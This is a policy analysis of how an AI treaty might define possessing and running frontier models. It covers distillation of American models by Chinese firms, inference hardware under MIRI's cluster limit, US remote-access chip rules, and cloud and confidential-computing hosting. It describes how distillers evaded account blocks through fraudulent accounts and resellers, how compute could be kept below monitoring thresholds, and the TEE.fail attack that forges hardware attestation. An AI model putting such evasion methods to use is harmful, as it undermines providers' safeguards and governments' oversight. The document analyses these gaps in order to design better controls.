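In distillation, developers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model they train on them the student. Google researchers introduced a version of the method in 2015 that uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

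loss = −(sum over all tokens of: teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student learns both the right answer and the probability the teacher assigns to each wrong one.

An API customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". The loss is then the negative log of the probability the student gives that word. This carries less information, so the student needs more examples. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner 2026) that distillation today often means prompting one model to write training data for another. A developer sends the teacher many questions, discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

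AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's models in 2024 to train a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive query once and train on the answer repeatedly.

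The teacher model's reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because it shows the student model how to work through a problem. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on 800,000 examples, produced largely with R1. The student scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, with no examples from R1, it scored 47. A customer who sees only summaries of the reasoning would probably do worse than DeepSeek, which had R1's full reasoning.

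Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of building a model but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The student must already be a capable model, so the developer still needs chips, data and skilled engineers. But the distillation stage itself takes very little computing. Training a model the size of R1 once on 16 billion tokens of collected output would take about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of R1's original training. MIRI's draft allows up to 10^22 operations of post-training without oversight, so a limit on training compute would not by itself stop a large distillation campaign.

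### The accusations against six Chinese companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

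According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switched routes when a provider blocked one. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the data.

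China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment.

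Moonshot had already denied a similar charge in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but Moonshot could still have used them for a last round of fine-tuning, which can take days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers saw no evidence for the charge and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

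Some details in the September advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list as written cannot explain how good the original R1 was. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and distill without using OpenAI's API.

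Chinese developers are known to distill American models, since some have described it in their own papers, but how much of their progress distillation explains is still in dispute. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Yusuf Mahmood similarly told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies use distillation to create near-frontier models "without costly innovation". Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner considers it unlikely to be the main factor, though she adds that public information does not show how large its role is.

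Toner's position fits the public evidence best. Scale is a poor guide to how much distillation matters, although the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it is the core of the strategy. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot, as DeepSeek's own experiment suggests. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the same model trained with and without outputs from American models, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

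*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. This may be a partial test of whether distillation is the main driver of Chinese models' progress. If it is, those models should start to fall further behind, unless their developers collect the data from other providers. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 would also widen the gap, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

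### Whether a distilled model is a copy

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs contains none of the teacher's weights, so drafters who wanted to call it a copy would have to define a model by what it can do. The argument for doing so is that a dangerous skill is no safer when a model learns it from another model's outputs. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

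New York's legislature has tried to cover such models. In June 2025 it passed a version of the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The bill also covered models made from these by "knowledge distillation" at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to produce a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

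Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute and has no clause on distillation, so the 2025 wording is safer to cite as an example of drafting than as current New York law.

The word "smaller" would cause problems in a treaty that borrowed that wording. American developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so a Chinese company might not know whether its student was smaller than the teacher, and a larger student would not be covered. The cost condition is also ambiguous. If it covers all the computing used to make the student, DeepSeek's $5.6 million would have put V3 just over the threshold, assuming that V3 was a distilled model. If it covers only the distillation stage, almost no model would qualify, because training a model of R1's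 size on 16 billion tokens would cost about $6,000, at $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed.

Drafters would do better to treat a model distilled from a frontier model as a new model and ask whether it crosses the agreement's threshold. If the threshold is a capability test, the origin of the training data doesn't matter. If it is training compute, the agreement would also need a rule against deliberately training on a frontier model's outputs, because distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute. The rule should apply to developers and not to people who download the model, because they can't tell how its weights were produced. It should cover only systematic collection of outputs, because the web is full of AI-written text and almost every new model trains on some of it.

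### Duties for providers

An agreement can restrict access to a model without calling it possession. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) in the US House in June 2026 to let companies cooperate on AI security without breaking competition law. It lists three risks separately: unauthorized access to or use of AI, copying of model weights, and systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". A treaty could attach a different duty to each and count only holding the weights as possession.

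The most direct approach would be to require providers to check who their customers are, as banks do, and refuse those the agreement bars. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The transfer stations and the 24,000 accounts show how customers get around such rules. Stricter checks would catch more of these customers, but Toner warns that the checks would also flag legitimate ones and make the products harder to use.

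An agreement might instead require approval for any customer who sends more than a certain number of requests a month. Such a limit would be more useful against one large customer, such as a foreign ministry or a research institute that buys access openly, than against a campaign spread over many accounts. A campaign of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary work.

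The three American agencies recommend looking for patterns across many accounts, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and sharing the findings among model providers and cloud companies. Latta's amendment would remove one legal obstacle to that sharing. The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. Requiring this in a treaty would be risky, because a wrongly suspected hospital or engineer would get worse answers without knowing it.

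Opinions differ on whether providers can manage the problem themselves. A writer at Just Security, a forum on law and national security, argues that private technical defences have not been enough and that Washington should impose sanctions on the companies responsible. Anthropic's more recent figures are encouraging but cover only its own models. Distillers can move to whichever provider has the weakest checks, so minimum duties for all providers would do more than one company's efforts. An agreement is a natural place to set them.

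Drafters could also restrict access only for states that stay outside the agreement. MIRI has suggested that if the need arose, non-parties could lose the right to rent chips in member states or to use models there through APIs. This would let customers in member states keep their access and give other governments a reason to join. It would be least effective against a country with strong open-weight models of its own. Resellers in member states would also have to check their customers. A complete ban would cut off ordinary people in non-member states, who may have had no say in their government's decision not to join. Barring only governments, armed forces and AI developers would avoid this, though a government could still ask a private citizen to open an account.

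## Running inference and the hardware it needs

An API provider can cut off its customers because it runs the model. Running the model also makes the provider a possessor under the operation definition, which does not cover API customers or people with forgotten downloads. Governments could try to enforce a rule based on this definition by limiting chips, which are much easier to count than files. How well this would work depends on how few chips a frontier model needs to run.

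### From a request to an answer

The operator's software first copies the weights from disk into the chips' fast memory, giving each chip a share. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model loads in under three minutes.

When a request arrives, the software splits it into tokens, and the chips process them together. For each token they keep some intermediate results in memory, in a key-value cache, so that they don't have to repeat the work. The model then writes its answer token by token, and the software turns the tokens back into words and sends them to the user. It can then discard the cache, but it normally keeps the weights loaded for the next request.

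DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. An H100 running at full speed could do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer in under a tenth of a second. In practice the answer takes far longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time and the chips must read weights from memory for each one.

Inference doesn't change the weights. An inspector who examines the files later cannot tell from them whether anyone has run the model.

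### Who runs the model

Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a software company. The software company loads them onto chips it rents from a cloud host, and an engineer at a bank sends the model a request. Most people would say the software company runs the model, because it chose the weights, started the program and can stop it, even though the host's machines do the arithmetic, the engineer's request triggers it and the developer gave permission for all of it.

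A treaty could adopt that view and define the operator as whoever chooses which weights a set of chips loads and can start and stop the program. The engineer would then be a user and the host a supplier, though either might still have duties. If the treaty instead counted everyone whose actions contribute to a run, the operation definition would cover API customers and lose its main advantage over the access definition.

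Some arrangements need their own clause. Partners who each run some of a model's layers should count as joint operators, because otherwise none of them would count as running the model. An AI agent with a cloud account could rent chips and load a model without a person deciding that it should, so the treaty would have to attribute the run to whoever operates the agent. Fine-tuning needs no separate clause, because each training step begins by running the model on an example.

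### Any use, or use above a set scale

Miotti and Wasil's draft bans any use of a model above its compute threshold. The rule is easy to state, and an operator cannot avoid it by splitting work into small pieces. But a student who asks R1 a single question on a university server would break it, and inspectors would almost never find out.

A rule with a minimum scale would exempt the student. Drafters could set the minimum in chips, operations or tokens. Chips are the easiest for inspectors to count, but a chip count measures an operator's capacity rather than its use. A minimum set in operations would favour efficient models. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token needs 27 times as many operations per token as R1, so R1's operator could produce 27 times as much text before reaching the same minimum. A minimum set in tokens would most closely track what users receive,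 but inspectors would depend on logs that the operator can edit.

Whether a minimum scale makes sense depends on the danger. Automating AI research or hacking thousands of companies takes many tokens, so a limit on scale reduces the harm. If a model could explain how to make a pandemic virus, one answer of a few thousand tokens might be enough, and only a ban on any use would address that danger.

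### What fits on sixteen chips

MIRI's proposed treaty would monitor every "covered chip cluster", defined as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The draft is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Two standard servers of eight H100s each are just within the limit, and a third in the same building would put the owner over it. According to a note in the draft, the limit is twice the one the book called clearly safe, but is "likely still safe for some time yet".

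The draft measures capacity in total processing performance (TPP), a unit from American export law. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840. The limit for a cluster is 253,440, which equals 16 H100s. TPP does not account for memory, which determines whether a model fits on the hardware.

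The table shows which copies of a one-trillion-weight model fit on each of four clusters, all within MIRI's limit. The H200 is a later NVIDIA chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market under earlier export rules, which restricted arithmetic speed, so it has less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory.

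| Cluster | Capacity in H100s | Total memory | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | 8-bit copy (1,000 GB) | 16-bit copy (2,000 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 | 640 GB | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 107 H20s | Just under 16 | 10,272 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits five times |

The 4-bit copy needs seven H100s, which together have 560 gigabytes of memory. Since an 8-bit copy performs almost as well as a 16-bit one, an operator with 16 H100s loses little performance by not having H200s.

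The cache also takes up memory. R1 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token conversation, about as long as a novel, takes 7 gigabytes. Models with older designs can need several times as much. With an 8-bit copy of the trillion-weight model loaded, 16 H100s have 280 gigabytes left, enough for 40 such conversations if the model stores its cache as compactly as R1.

This arithmetic matches what at least one developer recommends. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion weights. The company's deployment guide lists 16 H200s or H20s as the smallest cluster that can run the 8-bit version with long inputs. Sixteen H20s have about the same TPP as two and a half H100s, so by MIRI's measure this frontier-sized model runs on less than a sixth of the permitted capacity.

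### How much a small cluster can do

Memory also limits how fast a cluster writes. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, and for a single user the speed has a simple ceiling:

tokens per second = memory read per second ÷ size of the weights used per token

Sixteen H100s can read about 54 terabytes a second from memory. A model that used all of its trillion 8-bit weights for each token could therefore generate at most about 54 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion weights per token, so its limit is above 1,600 tokens a second, though delays in passing data between chips keep the real speed far below that. A cluster can serve many users at once because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to several conversations.

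In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that its service had used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips over one day and generated 168 billion tokens. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, but a small cluster is less efficient because it has fewer chips across which to spread the model's experts. If 16 chips reached a third of that rate, they could run over 100 AI agents continuously, each generating 50 tokens a second. R1 would leave enough memory on 16 H100s for about 87 simultaneous conversations of 100,000 tokens each, so the speed and memory estimates roughly agree.

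A hundred agents would considerably help a weapons laboratory or a group of hackers. A company serving a whole country would need far more, and so would a developer trying to automate its research as fast as the leading laboratories. The chip limit therefore restrains mass use of a model but allows a small team to use it intensively.

The limit works reasonably well for training. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, the amount above which MIRI would ban training outright. The chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would likewise start by distinguishing training from inference. MIRI would let people keep existing models and did not choose the limit to restrain them. The limit becomes a problem if a treaty relies on it to enforce a ban on holding or running a model, because someone with stolen weights could run them on two servers that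 are exempt from inspection.

The draft's networking rules also suit training better than inference. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Computers that train a model must exchange huge amounts of data. If R1 were split between two buildings for inference, the two halves would exchange only about 14 kilobytes per token, so a 25-gigabit connection could carry more than 200,000 tokens a second. Only the clause on shared workloads would count the chips in both buildings as one cluster. That clause might not cover an operator with complete copies in 50 buildings, because the copies do not need to communicate.

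Adding a memory limit would help with the largest models. American export policy already includes thresholds for both processing performance and memory bandwidth. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, officials consider licences for sales to China case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. For a treaty, total memory would matter more than bandwidth because it determines whether the model fits.

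Smaller models would fall below any practical memory limit. A copy of R1 compressed to 2.7 bits per weight takes about 226 gigabytes and fits on three H100s. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fits on one. In early 2025, hobbyists ran R1 at 8 bits from ordinary computer memory, without AI chips, on servers costing around $6,000. Their speed of six to eight tokens a second was slow but usable for one person. A government that wanted to stop everyone who holds such models from running them would have to control ordinary computers.

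### Renting the chips

A holder can rent hardware instead of owning it. Renting 16 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $960 a day. American law long treated renting differently from buying. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips since November 2023, because the requirement depends on where the parent company is based. But the same subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without a licence.

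The gap goes back to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rules governed goods, software and technology that moved to another country or person, and a customer who rented computing time received none of these. This made sense for most business customers at the time, but once American officials began restricting chips to slow Chinese AI, the exemption let companies use the chips without receiving them.

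US officials addressed remote access to computing in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a warning to its guidance for exporters about supplying computing services to help certain foreign companies train a model whose weights the rule controlled. The warning did not mention running a finished model. A year later, the bureau required applicants for some chip licences to list any remote users based in, or owned from, China or seven other places. The buyer also had to screen out unauthorized remote users.

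The rule of 19 November 2026 went further. It is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

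"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 47 times MIRI's limit. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several that work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether officials might count their sites together.

The exporter must apply for the licence if it knows about the Chinese customers before the chips leave. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner, its operator or any other party that makes the transfer must apply, even if that party had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, because it does not consider them the same threat to national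 security.

The rule regulates the supply of chips, regardless of which model a customer runs on them. The bureau says it is concerned about computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, but a customer can do a good deal of both below the threshold. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s without triggering the requirement. They could hold dozens of copies of a trillion-weight model, and are about two-fifths as many chips as DeepSeek used to serve all its customers in early 2025. Running at half speed, they could also perform, in about four months, as many operations as it took to train R1.

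The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. An international agreement could avoid this gap by applying the same test to computing supplied from anywhere, including the state that drafted the rule.

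The rule seems to be affecting business already. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips and that banks have paused related loans. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, which may explain some of this, so it is too early to say how much the remote-access provision has contributed.

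### Whether queries count as computing power

A Chinese company that sends requests to a hosted model also uses foreign chips, though the provider decides which chips and what they run. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the new control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, supplied "to or for" the companies concerned. Answering a company's requests could be seen as computing done for it, and an API could be seen as indirect access to the chips that run the model.

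The bureau's older guidance points the other way, because it did not treat remote use of hosted software as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows that guidance but doesn't entirely overturn it. An API customer can also use the chips only to query that model, whereas someone who rents them can load any model or train a new one. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover ordinary queries, but a provider that reserved a large block of chips for one Chinese customer would be taking a risk. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the question in a later version of the rule.

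Even if queries count, few customers would reach the threshold. At the rate DeepSeek reported, 757 H100s would generate about 70 billion tokens a day. They could generate the roughly 16 billion tokens in the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers in less than six hours. Officials might add up the usage of all of a provider's Chinese customers, which would bring a large provider closer to the threshold. But a threshold designed for renting chips would still be a clumsy way to stop distillation.

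### Copies that nobody is running

The most serious weakness of the operation definition is that it ignores dormant copies, which a government could put to use within hours. A government without suitable chips could rent 16 in about the time it takes to open an account, if a host has them available. Other governments might notice months of training in a large data centre, but they would have almost no warning that a dormant copy was about to be used.

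Supporters of the definition can correctly reply that the chips and electricity used by a large service are easier to detect than files. A hundred thousand H100s draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and an operator cannot easily hide the building, the power lines or the purchase of the chips. But a small installation is much easier to hide. Two servers with 16 H100s in total draw about 20 kilowatts at most, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars, and would fit in an ordinary office building.

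Governments may not know where all the chips are, even when large numbers are involved. Nanos and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power over a million H100s, have reached China despite American restrictions. They base this partly on trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much in servers, by value, from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the difference comes from ordinary servers and from goods that pass lawfully through other countries, so the statistics alone do not prove smuggling on that scale.

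Drafters might try to cover dormant copies by counting a party as an operator if it has both the weights and enough chips to run them. This would catch a government that kept a banned model next to an idle server, but also a university that had an old copy of R1 and used its chips for weather forecasts. A party could avoid the rule by owning no chips and renting them when it wanted to run the model. If the clause also counted chips that a party could rent, nearly everyone with a copy of the weights would be an operator, and the definition would cover almost the same parties as one based on custody.

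The operation definition is therefore most useful for models that are dangerous mainly when run at large scale. An agreement could let people keep R1 and similar models but forbid anyone to run them above a set scale. This would spare archives and students, and direct inspectors to the few companies with enough hardware to exceed the limit. For a model that one person could use to cause a disaster, governments would need the custody definition.

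## Cloud hosts and the states where their machines stand

Dormant copies of frontier models are often stored on a cloud host's disks. Read literally, the custody definition makes the host a possessor of every model its customers store. Whether that is sensible depends on what the host can do with the files, which varies widely, sometimes within a single cloud.

### Four ways to host a model

A hosted copy involves a file, a key if the file is encrypted, administrator rights (the power to log in to the machines and change what they run), and the power to switch the model off. In a managed service, the host has nearly all of these. Amazon Bedrock, a managed service run by Amazon's cloud company AWS, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. AWS puts each developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon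 Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An article on AWS's community site adds that the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. A developer would therefore have to ask AWS to stop its model on Bedrock.

AWS also polices its customers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and its staff may read conversations that its software has flagged. AWS does not share this material with the developers, and it may suspend a customer's access to any model. If an agreement required providers to look for distillation, AWS would have to do much of that work on Bedrock.

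OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure work in much the same way. Microsoft hosts them on servers it describes as entirely its own, where they have no contact with OpenAI's services. Customers can fine-tune a model and keep the result to themselves. Microsoft encrypts that version on disk, and the customer can add its own key, but the encryption applies only while the version isn't deployed. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes a similar choice on Bedrock. A customer who supplies the key must also let Bedrock use it, because Bedrock has to decrypt the weights to run them. The customer can disable its version by withdrawing that permission, but until then AWS's machines can read the weights.

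Claude is available on Azure under different terms. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between Azure's machines and Anthropic's own, and Anthropic runs the service in both cases. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, also from Anthropic, confirms that the company operates the inference for models hosted on Azure. Two models in the same Azure catalogue can therefore have different operators, though customers may hardly notice.

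A sealed installation puts the model in the customer's own building. Google has sold Gemini this way since 2025, on servers that can work without an internet connection. In the strictest version, the servers store the weights encrypted, and the chips decrypt them only for software the developer has approved. The customer can cut the power but cannot copy the weights in readable form. The developer can switch the model off only if it keeps a network connection to the servers or builds in a licence that expires, and a customer who wants to be independent will resist both.

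Governments that run models on classified networks want even more independence. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, made the details of one such deployment public. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. The company replied in an April court filing that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

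Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor, and after that it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it. A federal judge found in August that nobody had rebutted this, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic's restrictions on use exist only in the contract. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using. When the department decided to drop Claude, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove it from their systems, which Anthropic could not have done for them.

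| Arrangement | Where the file is | Who has the key | Administrator rights | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service, such as Bedrock or OpenAI's models on Azure | Host's machines | Host, and sometimes the customer for a fine-tuned version | Host | Host |
| Claude hosted on Azure | Host's machines | Probably the developer | Developer for the service, host for the machines | Either |
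| Sealed installation | Customer's building | The chips, on the developer's terms | Supplier or an approved contractor | Customer; supplier only with a connection or expiring licence |
| Classified cloud | Government's or contractor's machines | Government or its contractors | Government or its contractors | Government |

The classified cloud is the clearest case of a transfer. The government has both custody and control of that copy, and Anthropic has neither, even if the contract lets it forbid some uses. In a managed service, the host can also run the model without the developer's help. Microsoft says that for some models it hosts, the developer remains accountable under the licence for the model and its outputs. An agreement between states need not accept the way companies divide responsibility between themselves.

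### What a host can read under confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk, but they must be decrypted while the model runs. On a normal rented machine, the host's administrators could in principle copy them from memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory, and the AI chip accepts encrypted data and decrypts it only inside its own package. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely used AI chip with this feature. Its fast memory holds the weights unencrypted, but that memory is inside the package, and the hardware blocks the host's software from reading it.

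Before a developer sends the key for its weights, it needs to check through remote attestation that the distant machine works this way. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The developer then sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it together with the fingerprint and a public key that it has just created inside the protected area.

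The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weight key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected area can decrypt the weight key, so the host cannot read it when passing it on.

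The host can still see the encrypted file and its size, how many chips are running, how much electricity they use, and when requests arrive. It can copy or delete the encrypted file, refuse to start the machine, or turn it off. If the hardware works as intended, the host cannread the weights or the conversations, or run the model with software it chooses.

That condition is doubtful when the host is the suspect, because the host can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that fits between a memory module and the rest of the computer and records the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, so the researchers could recognize repeated values and work out secrets from them, including signing keys used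 for attestation on Intel processors. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation report for an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI chips.

Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to resist physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers or a dishonest administrator, but a government that hosts another country's model can send engineers into the building. One successful attack would be enough, because a developer deceived by a false report would send the key, and the host could then keep a readable copy of the model permanently. A state that could make the manufacturer sign false certificates or altered firmware would not even need physical access to the machine.

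A host that uses confidential computing therefore holds both the encrypted weights and the chip that contains the key, though it can fairly claim that it cannot read the weights without breaking its own hardware. An agreement could accept that claim as a reason for lighter duties if the host also kept the machines in locked cages with cameras and tamper seals, let inspectors look for added devices, and replaced hardware whose certificates the manufacturer had withdrawn. Inspectors would have little reason to accept the claim from a government with an intelligence interest in the model.

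AWS says that, apart from the abuse checks, Bedrock's data security is "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff cannot access the data. AWS designed and runs the controls, so outsiders have to trust AWS or its auditors. Attestation shifts much of that trust to the chip's manufacturer, which is an improvement only for people who trust the manufacturer more.

### Three rules for the host

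An agreement could count every host as a full possessor, count only hosts that know about the model, or make hosts custodians with lesser duties.

| Rule | AWS selling a model on Bedrock | Host renting out plain machines | Host using confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full possessor | Possesses | Possesses whatever customers store | Possesses a file it cannot read |
| Possessor with knowledge | Possesses | Only if it learns of the model or ignores clear signs | Rarely, unless the customer tells it |
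| Custodian | Must record, secure and delete | Same duties | Same duties, plus physical protection |

A rule that treats hosts as full possessors of the models on their machines would be easy to apply, since inspectors would only have to find the machine and its owner. It would also give hosts a strong reason to keep banned models out. But a host can't tell whether an encrypted file contains a banned model. It could comply only by refusing encrypted storage or large rentals to customers it didn't know well, which would hurt banks and hospitals more than a government determined to hide a model in its own building.

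A knowledge rule is fairer but rewards a host for asking no questions. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States never enforced and has now repealed, addressed this by specifying when hosts should ask. The warning is the 28th "red flag", or circumstance that should make an exporter suspicious, in AGORA's copy of the rule. It applied to a cloud provider helping to train a controlled model for a company based outside the United States and the 18 allied places. If the customer then moved the weights abroad without a licence, the provider risked having "aided and abetted" a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

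The warning required only modest effort from the provider, which did not have to inspect any files, and a customer could lie. But a provider that had asked and kept the answer could not later claim that it had never considered the matter. An agreement on possession could extend the duty to cover customers who only store or run a model. A host could ask any customer renting enough chips to run a frontier model what it was running, who developed it, and which company held the key. The chip threshold would have to be low, since 16 suitable chips are enough to run a model with a trillion weights.

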